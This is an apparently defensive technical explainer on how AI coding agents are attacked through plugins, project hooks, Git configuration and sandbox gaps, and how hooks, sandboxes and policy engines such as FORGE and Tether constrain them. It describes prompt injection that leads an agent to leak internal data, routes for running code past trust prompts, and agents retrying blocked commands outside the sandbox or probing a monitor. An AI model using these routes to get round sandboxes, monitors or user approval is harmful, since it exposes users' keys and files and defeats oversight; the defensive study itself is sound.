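A marketplace for agent plugins can be much simpler than the Chrome Web Store. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), it is a catalogue that lists where the agent can fetch each plugin, often from a Git repository. Most developers use Git to record versions of their code. Whoever controls the repository can change the plugin's code at any time without asking the marketplace.

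Git identifies each saved version, called a commit, by a 40-character hash calculated from its contents, so any change to the code produces a different hash. Suppose a company reviews a formatting plugin and pins it by listing the reviewed commit's hash in its catalogue. The author later sells the repository, and the buyer adds code that copies passwords. The buyer's version has a different hash, so an agent that honours the pin keeps installing the reviewed one. But the pin covers only what is in the repository, so a reviewer still has to check whether the plugin downloads more code when it runs.

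Attackers do gain control of repositories. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* cites the company's earlier research on how 925 skills were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR Security sells a vetted marketplace, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

A compromised plugin may also reach more products than before. In August 2026, GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and others published a shared plugin format that lets developers build a plugin once for all compatible agents (GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026)).

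### Four agents that didn't check the pin

Plugin4Shell is AIR Security's name for a flaw it found in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. These agents requested the pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report the pinned version. Using a trustworthy marketplace didn't prevent this, even if its reviewers had read every line of the plugin. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) points out that with automatic updates on, the attack didn't even need a click from the user.

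The millions of affected agents in AIR Security's headline were exposed, not necessarily attacked. An attacker first had to control the repository of a plugin that the victim used.

The disclosure took about four months:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | AIR Security found the flaw |
| June | It informed all four vendors |
| 16 June | Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.179, which contains the fix |
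| 17 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR Security |
| 4 August | Google confirmed that it would not patch Gemini CLI, which it is retiring |
| 12 August | AIR Security verified OpenAI's fix in Codex 0.146.0 |
| 17 September | AIR Security published its findings |
| 27 September | Digital Matters found no sign of a Copilot fix in GitHub's changelog |

Claude Code and Codex users therefore need only the version listed in the table or a newer one. Copilot had no reported fix as of late September. Gemini CLI will not get one, and Google had already moved its consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June.

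Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the repair as one line that checks the received code against the pin and stops if they differ. All four vendors had left it out. According to Digital Matters, GitHub's documentation described pinned installs as immune to later changes in the repository, so a careful reader would have had less reason to check.

OpenAI listed its fix in the Codex changelog, but Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.179 cover connection drops, scrolling and plugin loading without mentioning the pin. One reason to keep quiet is that a clear description in June could have helped attackers while the other agents were still vulnerable. But an administrator who updates only when the notes mention a security fix could have stayed on a vulnerable version for three months. By 18 September none of the four vendors had published a security advisory.

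A marketplace couldn't fix the flaw, because the agent resolves the pin. It could reduce the risk by accepting plugins only from certain hosting services, but AIR Security notes that this would exclude services the agents officially support and wouldn't protect Gemini CLI at all. A company can go further by keeping its own copy of each reviewed plugin in a repository that the original author can't change, though it then has to maintain the copies.

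### What workspace trust holds back

A team's project can deliver a shared `block-rm.sh` to every colleague, and a stranger's project can deliver a hostile script in the same way.

When a user opens an unfamiliar project in an interactive session, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. According to Anthropic, the prompt lists the allow rules in the project's settings and any additional directories those settings would let the agent access. Claude Code applies these only after the user accepts, but it applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately.

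Suppose the project has an allow rule for `Bash(npm test *)` and a deny rule for `Read(.env)`. The allow rule is risky because `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines, so a hostile project could use it to run its own code without a prompt. The deny rule can only keep the agent from reading a file. At worst, a malicious deny rule would stop the agent from doing its work.

This reasoning doesn't extend to hooks, even ones that only refuse actions, because a hook could do anything before it refuses. Claude Code can't distinguish a protective hook from a malicious one by the setting that starts it, so in interactive sessions project hooks don't run until the user trusts the project. A team that wants a restriction to apply before then has to write it as a permission rule.

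#### One answer for the whole repository

Trust normally covers the entire repository, except for other repositories nested inside it. Once a user approves a folder, it stays approved in every later session. Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that in February 2026 researchers objected to this persistence in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three vendors closed the report without a fix.

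If users were asked again after every change, they would probably tire of the prompt and stop reading it, as they do with permission prompts. But a project can change a lot after the user approves it. A developer might trust a project in January, when it has no hooks, and download a colleague's changes in June. If an attacker has taken over the colleague's account, those changes could include a hook that copies files.

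#### Sessions without a prompt

Claude Code never shows the trust prompt in unattended sessions started with `claude -p` or through its Agent SDK. In these sessions, it skips the project's allow rules unless the user has trusted that exact folder, but it can still run the project's code through hooks.

Anthropic advises people to decide what such a session may run before starting it in a repository they didn't write. `--setting-sources user` makes Claude Code ignore the project's settings files. `--bare` excludes the project's hooks, skills and plugins, but the project's environment settings still apply. Neither option is on by default, so whoever sets up an automated job has to know about them.

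#### What counts as consent

Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reported that a regression in Claude Code's trust prompt let a downloaded project run code outside the sandbox after one keypress. The code needed no keypress to run on the machines that companies use to build and test code automatically. Anthropic declined the report, saying that a user who accepts the prompt consents to the project's full configuration.

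That argument depends on what the prompt shows, since people can't meaningfully consent to settings they haven't been shown. Anthropic has since improved the version of the prompt that appears when a user moves a running session into an untrusted folder. It now also lists the hooks and helper commands that the folder's settings would activate. Environment settings turned out to matter too, but Anthropic's description of the list doesn't mention them.

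### Codex's second review, and what it leaves out

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 2026) compared what a project can run in Codex and Claude Code after the user trusts it but before they type their first prompt. Codex handles hooks more carefully than Claude Code does. After the user trusts a project, Codex asks them to review the exact definition of each command hook that isn't managed by an administrator, and skips any they haven't approved. It stores a hash of each definition, so if a definition changes, the user has to review it again.

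Antunovic's objection is therefore weaker for hooks in Codex, but the user reviews only a hook's definition. If the definition is "run `check.sh`", somebody can replace the contents of `check.sh` after the user approves the hook, and Codex won't require another review because the definition is the same. A hash of the script would detect this change, but not changes to any other files the script calls, directly or indirectly.

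Other configuration gets no second review. For example, a Codex project can define a local MCP server, which Codex starts as soon as the user trusts the project. The researchers used one to run their own code before the first prompt. In Claude Code, where hooks get no second review either, they used the project's environment settings to make it run a program from the repository instead of Git. Neither attack needed a hook, a response from the model or an approved shell command.

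Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review* reports tests of Codex CLI 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185, both on a Mac. Newer versions may behave differently. Blocking these two methods wouldn't be enough, because many programs take instructions from environment settings and a list of forbidden settings will always miss some. Datadog offers a search command that finds common places for such code, but warns that a clean result doesn't prove a project is safe.

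Criminals already use this route. Datadog cites three malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran each time a developer reopened an affected project. Datadog also cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects. The editor Visual Studio Code then ran a task from those projects.

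The recruiters' trick shows the limits of asking users whether they trust a project. A job applicant who has to fix a bug in an unfamiliar project can't judge whether to trust it, and refusing means giving up on the job. Datadog recommends treating trust as permission to run the project's code, and opening unfamiliar projects on a disposable machine without passwords or keys. This is sound advice, though it takes more effort than answering a prompt.

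### Eight flaws in how agents used Git

On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed a group of flaws in coding agents, which run Git in the background when they open a project to check which files have changed. In seven agents, the repository's own Git configuration could make this step run a command chosen by an attacker, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). The command ran with the user's full permissions, outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt, whereas Datadog's attacks needed the user to trust the folder first.

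Four of the eight flaws were still unpatched at publication:

| Agent | Status in early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Codex CLI | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | Fixed |
| Claude Code, first flaw | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, second flaw | Unpatched |
| Hermes Agent | Unpatched |
| Qwen Code | Unpatched |
| Grok Build | Unpatched |

Later in September, Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) advised Claude Code users to run version 2.1.265 or newer, but still described one path as unresolved.

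The flaws can be exploited only if the whole folder arrives as files, for example in a zip archive or on a USB stick, because `git clone` doesn't copy a repository's local configuration. Digital Matters concludes that cloning is safe and accepting a folder is risky. That is true for these flaws, but Datadog's attacks use settings in ordinary project files, which a clone includes.

*Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) points out that Visual Studio Code closed the same kind of gap in 2021. In November 2025, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running a Git status check before the user accepted the trust prompt, but Manifold found the same startup behaviour again in a version from June 2026. Five of Manifold's eight reports duplicated earlier reports by others, so the flaws were evidently not hard to find.

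Part of the difficulty is that an agent may need Git to decide what to trust. Claude Code normally treats the file `.claude/settings.local.json` as the user's own and applies its allow rules even before the user has trusted the folder. If the file is part of the repository's shared history, a stranger may have written it, so Claude Code should not apply its rules until the user trusts the folder. Claude Code has to run Git to check this, but running Git in an untrusted folder was the dangerous step. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now usually waits until the user has trusted the folder before running Git or applying the file's rules.

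### An interface for checks is also a way to run code

The malicious npm packages used the same kind of hook a developer might use to test a guard when a session starts. Any interface that lets users run their own checks also gives an attacker somewhere to put a program.

Removing hooks would offer limited protection, because Datadog's attacks worked without them and the Git flaws needed no extension at all. The Git flaws were mistakes in the part of the vendors' own code that runs before any hook or permission rule can apply.

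Plugin4Shell was also a failure of a built-in control. Users could review a plugin and pin it, but they couldn't add the missing comparison to Codex or Copilot. Once Anthropic and OpenAI added it, everyone who updated was protected, including people who had never heard of the flaw. Google decided that Gemini CLI wasn't worth repairing, so its users had to switch to another program.

In November 2026, KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* described a new GitHub setting that makes Copilot accept hooks, skills and MCP servers only through plugins. Administrators who use it can supervise the marketplace route instead of several routes, and it should keep out a hook that arrives in a downloaded project. But a company that relies on pinned plugins then depends on Copilot to check the pin, so before turning the setting on, it should confirm with GitHub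 that Copilot does this.

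## Codex, OpenClaw and other agents: hooks above a fixed boundary

Hooks, permission rules and classifiers determine whether a command may start. In Codex and some other agents, a sandbox then limits what the command can do while it runs.

### The sandbox in Codex

Codex turns its sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands then have these limits:

- They can write only to the workspace, which is the current folder plus temporary folders such as `/tmp`.
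- They can't use the network.
- They can't change `.git`, `.codex` or `.agents` inside the workspace. These folders hold the project's history and the agent's configuration.

Suppose the agent runs a project's tests, and one test tries to change `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that the user's shell runs at startup:

1. Codex starts the test command inside the sandbox. On a Mac, it uses Apple's Seatbelt with a profile of permitted actions. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which gives the command a restricted view of the file system, and seccomp, which filters its requests to the kernel (the core of the operating system).
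2. The command starts the test, which inherits the same limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* confirms that this applies to anything Codex runs, including Git and package managers.
3. The test asks the kernel to open `~/.bashrc` for writing. The kernel refuses, because the file is outside the workspace.

These limits should also prevent accidents like the deleted home directories of July 2026, which mostly happened with the sandbox off.

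A separate setting, the approval policy, determines when Codex asks the user for approval. By default, Codex runs most commands inside the sandbox without asking, but asks before a command leaves it. Users can have a second model review these requests instead, and if that model fails or times out, the action doesn't run. The second model reviews only actions that already need approval, so it doesn't normally check what a command does inside the workspace.

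On a Mac, Codex refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the chosen limits. Inside a Docker container, the sandbox may not work. In that case, OpenAI suggests turning off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container, but warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

### Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands

Claude Code also has a sandbox, but it is off by default and doesn't work on native Windows. It covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not Claude Code's built-in file and web tools, hooks, mods or local MCP servers. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* calls it "the most common mistake" to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

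For example, a user might add `~/.ssh`, which holds keys for logging in to other computers, to the sandbox's `denyRead` list. The shell command `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` then fails, but the model can still open the file with the Read tool. The permission rule `Read(~/.ssh/**)` is a better choice because it blocks the Read tool, and Claude Code also adds it to the sandbox's limits, which block shell commands like `cat` while the sandbox is on.

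This sandbox also fails open, so if a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`. The model can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Usually the user or the auto mode classifier has to approve the retry, but an allow rule that matches the command approves it without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` turns these retries off.

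The sandbox helps protect other checks. Even in folders where commands can write, it blocks changes to Claude Code's settings files and hook folders, and no allow rule can lift this protection. A sandboxed command therefore can't disable the user's hooks by editing those files.

### Hooks in Codex

OpenAI's *Hooks* describes the Codex hook that runs before a tool call as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary". As of May 2026, it covered simple shell commands, file edits and MCP tools. It didn't cover web searches or some of the commands run through a newer shell mechanism.

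Codex hooks use much the same format as Claude Code's, so a team may want to use one script for both. But the two programs can handle the same output differently. If a script returns `ask`, Claude Code shows the user a prompt. Codex didn't support `ask` in May, so it reported an error and let the call continue. Exit code 2 blocks the call in both.

Another kind of Codex hook runs when Codex is about to ask the user for approval, and it can answer in the user's place. It can approve running a command outside the sandbox, unless any other hook refuses. Codex hooks therefore don't follow the tighten-only rule.

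Administrators can supply hooks that users can't disable, and can block all others. Codex doesn't distribute the hook scripts, so the company has to install and update them on each machine.

### An agent deletes a source folder

Suppose the model in Codex writes `rm -rf src`, and `src` holds the program's source code. Three checks could apply:

1. A project hook receives the text of the command and can refuse it.
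2. A built-in guard recognises common forms of forced deletion and asks the user, according to Vaughan, in *Destructive Command Defence in Depth*.
3. The sandbox permits the deletion, because `src` is in the workspace. OpenAI's *Permissions* defines write access to include deleting files, which an agent often has to do when it reorganises code.

The model could also delete the folder with a line of Python, which the built-in guard doesn't examine. Vaughan thinks the guard's narrow scope is deliberate, since false alarms would annoy every Codex user. A project's hook can be stricter because it affects only that project. It could run `git status` and refuse any command that mentions `src` while the folder contains uncommitted work. It would still miss a script that deletes the folder if the command that runs the script doesn't mention `src`.

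The sandbox limits the damage to uncommitted work. Commands can't change `.git`, so every committed version of `src` is preserved. The drawback is that the agent has to leave the sandbox to make a commit.

In Claude Code, turning on the sandbox can remove the approval prompt a user previously got for `rm -rf src`, because one of the two sandbox modes approves most sandboxed commands automatically. Hooks and matching deny rules still apply.

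Users can install a hook instead of writing one, and Vaughan describes two free options. In its strict mode, cc-safety-net blocks any command it can't interpret, whereas Destructive Command Guard lets a command through if its check times out or can't parse the text. Vaughan recommends the second approach, failing open, when a developer is watching, because the developer is the final safeguard. That safeguard is weak here because Codex doesn't prompt anyone about a deletion unless the built-in guard recognises it, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even when they were prompted.

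### A program reads a key

Suppose the agent runs `npm test`, and an attacker has taken over a library the tests use. The library opens the private key `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`. A hook that searches commands for `.ssh` receives only the text `npm test`, so it doesn't block the command.

Codex's default limits don't stop this either, because they restrict writing and network access but not reading. The library can't send the key directly to the attacker, but it could print the key, which would put it in the model's context, or hide it in a project file that someone later publishes.

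The user can block the read with a permission profile, a feature that was in beta in July 2026:

```toml
default_permissions = "project-edit"

[permissions.project-edit]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.project-edit.filesystem]
"~/.ssh" = "deny"
```

This keeps the usual workspace limits and also makes the kernel block any command in the sandbox from opening the key, whatever method the command uses. The rule doesn't cover MCP servers, which run outside the sandbox. According to *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (Vaughan, 2026), administrators can impose similar rules that users can't weaken.

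The rule is worth testing. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned that in April 2026 Codex could read almost any file, whatever the configuration. A profile can also look correct and have no effect, because Codex normally ignores it if any loaded configuration file contains the older setting `sandbox_mode`. To check, the user can ask Codex to run `ls ~/.ssh`, which should fail, and decline any request to retry it outside the sandbox. If the rule isn't working, the command reveals only file names.

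In Claude Code, an allow rule could undo the same protection. Suppose the sandbox stops the library from reading the key, which makes the tests fail. The model may then retry `npm test` outside the sandbox. If the user has an allow rule for `npm test`, the retry runs without a prompt and the library can read the key.

Blocking access to a credential would break programs that need it. For these programs, Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder and have its network proxy insert the real value only in requests to approved hosts.

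### OpenClaw: hooks that can refuse but not grant

People can send messages to an OpenClaw agent through chat services such as Discord, so a check may need to depend on who sent the message. OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* includes an example plugin that lets an agent's owner use every tool, lets maintainers read files, search the web and reply to messages, and refuses everyone else. If OpenClaw can't identify the sender, the plugin refuses the call.

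The plugin does this with a hook called `before_tool_call`, whose decisions follow the tighten-only rule. The hook can block a tool that is available to the model, but it can't add one that OpenClaw has left out or override the sandbox or the approval policy. If a hook returns `block: false`, OpenClaw treats this as no decision, so one plugin can't cancel another's block.

A hook can also ask for a person's approval. If nobody answers, OpenClaw now always refuses the call. An older option, now deprecated, let plugins allow it instead.

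An OpenClaw hook can change a call's inputs, but other hooks can't check the change because every hook receives the original version. If one plugin checks `rm -rf build` and another rewrites it to `rm -rf src`, the first never receives the new command. OpenClaw prevents this only after a hook has asked for approval, when it freezes the inputs so that nothing can change what the person is approving.

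### Hermes Agent: a file in a folder counts as consent

Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, has several kinds of hook with different rules. Its gateway hooks run in the process that connects the agent to chat services. To install one, a user puts two files in a folder inside `~/.hermes/hooks/`. Nous Research's *Event Hooks* explains that putting the files there counts as consent. Hermes loads the code the next time the gateway starts, without an approval prompt or a sandbox. The code has the same access as the gateway, including access to its credentials.

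Nous Research argues that anyone who can write to this folder could already run code by editing Hermes's configuration. That is true, but the agent may also be able to write there. If it ran a command that installed a gateway hook, Hermes would load the hook's code at the next start without further approval. A sandbox that limits writes to the workspace would prevent this, because the folder is in the user's home directory.

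Gateway hooks are mainly for logging and alerts, and if one crashes, Hermes records the error and continues. Plugins can also register a `pre_tool_call` hook to block tool calls. If this hook crashes or takes longer than 30 seconds, Hermes blocks the call and names the hook in the error message, so the failure gets noticed.

Nous Research turned one of Hermes's built-in features into a user-written one. An earlier version of Hermes started an agent at every launch to work through a checklist called BOOT.md. Some users didn't know the agent was running, and it failed to use their custom model settings. Nous Research removed the feature and published instructions for building it as a hook, so that users would have to choose it and could read the code.

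### Docker Agent: built-in hooks beside users' scripts

Docker's agent program runs its built-in hooks and users' scripts through the same system. According to Docker's *Hooks*, the built-in hooks are functions inside the program, so they don't depend on outside tools such as `jq`. One, which is on by default, removes passwords and keys from tool inputs, tool results and messages to the model. Another, which is off by default, records snapshots of the project so that the user can undo changes. It could restore a deleted `src` folder, except for files that Git ignores and new files larger than 2 MiB.

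Users who move a guard script from Claude Code to Docker Agent can easily register it in the wrong place, because Docker's `pre_tool_use` hooks normally skip calls that the program approves automatically, while Claude Code's `PreToolUse` hooks run even on calls that an allow rule approves. In Docker Agent, a check that must always run belongs under `tool_guard`, which also receives the final inputs after any rewrites. Docker's experimental WebAssembly version doesn't support `tool_guard` yet.

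If a hook of either kind fails, Docker Agent blocks the call by default. For most other kinds, it only gives a warning. It also skips any file in its `hooks.d` folder that it can't parse, and logs a warning. A typo in such a file could therefore remove a hook that would have blocked the call if the hook had failed.

Docker has also moved a check from a hook into the core. The built-in `safer_shell` hook used to check shell commands, but the core now classifies every command as safe, destructive or unknown. Old configurations that name the hook still work, but the hook now only attaches labels.

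### Amazon's gateway outside the agent

A check can also run outside the agent. AgentCore Gateway is an Amazon service that passes an agent's calls to remote tools. Customers can attach their own rules to it with AgentCore Policy, which became generally available in March 2026 (AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026)).

Suppose a shop's customer service agent tries to refund $800, and the only relevant policy permits refunds under $500:

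1. The agent sends the call to the gateway, with a token that identifies the user.
2. The gateway checks the call against the policies. At least one policy has to permit the call, and a single policy that forbids it overrides all the others.
3. No policy permits $800, so the gateway refuses, and the refund tool never receives the request.

The model sets the amount but can't change the identity in the token. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that checks scattered through agent and tool code become hard to audit. With a gateway, a security team can change a rule for every agent without editing any of them. But the gateway covers only calls that pass through it. A coding agent's local shell commands normally don't go through it, so the gateway wouldn't prevent the deletion of `src` or the theft of the key.

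If the gateway lacks permission to check the policies, it blocks every call. This can happen with a new gateway because Amazon's command-line tool creates gateways without the necessary permissions, and an administrator has to add them (AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions*).

Administrators can test a policy by having the gateway log its decisions without enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a count of the requests that the new policy would have decided differently. A count of zero shows that the policy wouldn't disrupt current traffic. However, a policy that matches nothing because of a mistake would also have a count of zero, so administrators still need to test the policy with a request it should refuse.

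The same option exists for the whole set of policies. If someone leaves it on after a test, no policy blocks anything, even those marked `ACTIVE`.

### The platforms compared

This table gives the position in each vendor's documentation as of the date shown:

| System | Who writes the check? | What happens when it fails? | Can an extension loosen the core? | How does an extension become trusted? | Can an administrator lock it? |
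|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex hooks (May 2026) | Users, plugin authors or administrators | After an unsupported answer, the call continues | Yes, a hook can approve a request to leave the sandbox | The user reviews its definition | Yes |
| Claude Code hooks (December 2026) | Users, plugin authors or administrators | The call continues by default | A hook can't override a deny rule, but on some machines a mod can | The user adds it, installs its plugin or trusts the project | Yes |
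| OpenClaw `before_tool_call` (September 2026) | Plugin authors | If nobody answers an approval request, OpenClaw refuses the call | No | The user loads or enables the plugin | Whoever runs the OpenClaw server chooses its plugins |
| Hermes `pre_tool_call` in plugins (December 2026) | Plugin authors | Hermes blocks the call | No, the hook can refuse or rewrite a call, or send it to a person | The user enables the plugin | Anyone who can write to the profile folder can change which plugins run |
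| Docker Agent hooks (November 2026) | Docker or users | Guards block the call, and most other hooks only give a warning | Yes, a hook can approve a call without a prompt | Someone adds it to the agent's file, the user's settings or the `hooks.d` folder | An agent can't suppress the user's global hooks |
| AgentCore Policy (October 2026) | The customer's administrators | Without permission to consult the policies, the gateway refuses every call | No, a policy that forbids a call overrides any that permit it | An authorised administrator creates the policy | Yes |

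The column on loosening the core covers only the decisions that an extension returns. A Hermes plugin can't approve a tool call, but it is still a program on the user's machine, and a malicious one could itself delete `src` or copy the key. AgentCore's policies don't have this risk, because they are declarative rules that Amazon's code evaluates.

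## Policy languages for agents: user-written rules in a tested engine

The refund policy in the AgentCore example permits any refund under $500, so an agent that can't refund $800 in one call can refund $400 twice. To prevent this, the company needs a rule that takes earlier calls into account. It could write a hook that keeps a running total, but it would then have to maintain that code.

With a policy language, users write such rules in a restricted notation, and a shared engine evaluates them before each action. Kubernetes' CEL policies and Chrome's declarativeNetRequest divide the work the same way. AgentCore customers write policies in Cedar, and in August 2026 AWS released an extension, Dogwood, whose rules can depend on the agent's earlier actions (InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026)). AWS argues that this approach can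 scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

### AgentSpec and a daily cap on transfers

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presented an early policy language for agents. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), conditions that must all be true for the rule to apply, and an enforcement action. The engine can stop the task, ask the user, run a preset action or have the model reconsider.

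Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the example of a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient. In plain notation, with AgentSpec's three parts and a cap of $500, the rule might look like this:

```
rule      daily_cap
trigger   transfer(recipient, amount)
check     paid_today(recipient) + amount > 500
enforce   refuse the transfer
```

Suppose the agent makes three calls on the same day:

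1. It tries to send Bob $300. His total so far is $0, and $300 is within the cap, so the engine allows the transfer and records $300 for Bob.
2. It tries to send Bob another $250. That would bring his total to $550, so the engine refuses. The total stays at $300 because no money moved.
3. It tries to send Carol $250. She has her own total, which is $0, so the engine allows the transfer.

The engine has to keep the totals and take the date from a clock that the agent can't change. The rest depends on the author of the rule. If `recipient` is an account number and Bob has two accounts, the agent can send him $1,000 a day without breaking the rule.

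In AgentSpec, part of a rule is still ordinary code. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the user must confirm any transfer that fails the check `is_to_family_member`, but somebody has to write the Python function that decides who counts as family. The engine calls this function at the right moment, even if the function's answer is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a robot arm and drive a simulated car. The coding agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests. The rules flagged 333 of them, and reviewers then let 58 of those through as harmless. Another 58 programs did not contain the flaw that the request had asked for. Excluding those, the rules flagged 91%, and most of the misses were side-channel leaks. With the rules in place, the robot carried out no hazardous tasks, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.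 The checks took milliseconds. The researchers wrote the coding rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the tests didn't measure how well such rules handle unfamiliar dangers.

Other languages specialise in the order of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which can require a shop's agent to identify a customer by email before it opens that customer's order. A solver checks each call while the model is still generating it, and has the model try again if the call breaks a rule. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2%.

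### FORGE: rules about where data came from

An email to an outside address may be harmless or a leak, depending on what the agent read before writing it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system built to distinguish these cases. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others.

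In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker:

1. The agent reads the document, and FORGE labels the result as untrusted.
2. The agent follows the hidden instruction and reads an internal file, which FORGE labels as sensitive.
3. The agent tries to email an outside address. FORGE traces the email back through the graph, finds that it may depend on both files, and refuses to send it.

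Users write the rules in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. This one blocks the email:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule refuses action `a` if the action sends something outside, has been influenced by untrusted input, and carries sensitive data. Other rules pass each label on to every event that depends on a labelled one, directly or through a chain of other events. The chain can include events from several agents because their messages to each other are in the same graph. Approvals work similarly. In MALADE, a group of agents that research drug side effects, an agent needs approval in its own session, not an earlier one, before it can query a US government database.

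Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on these cases and on two benchmarks. τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls:

| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Email example: trials in which secret data leaked | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| MALADE: unauthorised database queries in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| τ²-Bench, airline: tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
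| τ²-Bench, retail: tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed when there was no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |

In the AgentDojo tests, the agents also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. The rules prevented them from completing about a quarter of the tasks they could otherwise complete.

FORGE's median decision time was under a millisecond on the airline tasks. The agent's extra work after a refusal takes longer. In the email tests, the average run took 5.3 seconds without FORGE and between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds with it, depending on the policy.

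FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it, as long as every relevant action passes through FORGE and the facts it gives the rules are accurate. A program that opens its own network connection can avoid the check, and so can the agent's final reply to the user. Some AgentDojo attacks still worked because they only needed the agent to recommend a particular hotel in that reply.

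The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in the policy. In three AgentDojo runs without the reminders, hidden instructions got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user had set a price limit, but no rule checked the booking's price against it.

### Tether: proofs about the engine and the policy

FORGE's rules work best with tools whose effects are known in advance, such as one that sends emails, but a shell command can do almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, much as Caper does, and records the command's requests to the operating system. It translates these requests into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. A policy engine written in Lean, the proof language that *Agenra* also uses, then decides whether to keep the command's effects.

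For example, a company might label its inventory file as sensitive but allow the agent to upload status reports:

1. The agent uploads `report.txt`, and Tether allows it.
2. The agent copies the inventory into `report.txt`. Tether allows this too, but the report is now labelled sensitive.
3. The agent repeats the upload command from step 1, and Tether refuses.

A permission rule that only reads the command would treat both uploads alike.

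Sistla and colleagues proved several properties of the engine that hold for any policy, including that adding a permissive rule can't cancel another rule's refusal and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. Users can also state a goal for their own policy, such as keeping secret data from ever reaching an outside host. A language model then looks for either a proof or a sequence of actions that breaks the goal, and Lean checks the result. The researchers proved that the 24-rule policy in their tests meets seven such goals.

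The proofs assume the list of actions is correct, so they don't show that Tether translates a command's behaviour into the right actions. The researchers tested that translation with randomly generated workflows and an agent that tried to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed gaps, such as the handling of hard links, which give a file a second name. Users still have to label their files, because the theorems don't rule out the agent uploading the inventory if nobody has marked it as sensitive.

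In recorded coding sessions, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless sessions. An open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless sessions. When given Tether's policy as text, the open-source version caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless sessions.

This comparison favours Tether, because it includes only sessions in which Tether could trace and model every action. Tether can't yet follow data through databases or background processes, so it would have to block these outright. It also can't recognise malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers also refined the policy on benchmark sessions, so it may do worse on new ones.

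Tracing every command slowed the experiments significantly, though faster tracing tools exist. Tether's language also doesn't keep running totals yet, so it couldn't enforce the transfer cap.

### When refusals help agents finish their tasks

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that safety checks made an agent more useful on τ²-Bench's airline tasks, whereas FORGE's checks made agents less useful on AgentDojo. The airline booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. If an agent cancels a non-refundable ticket, it gets no error, and the task fails because the database is now wrong. With the small model GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

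The researchers added four checks as short Python functions rather than in a policy language. Each check compares a proposed change with the airline's records and either allows it or refuses it with a reason. If a check itself fails, it allows the change. One check covers cancellations, another covers baggage fees, a third stops changes to the number of passengers, and the last requires the agent to read a record before changing it.

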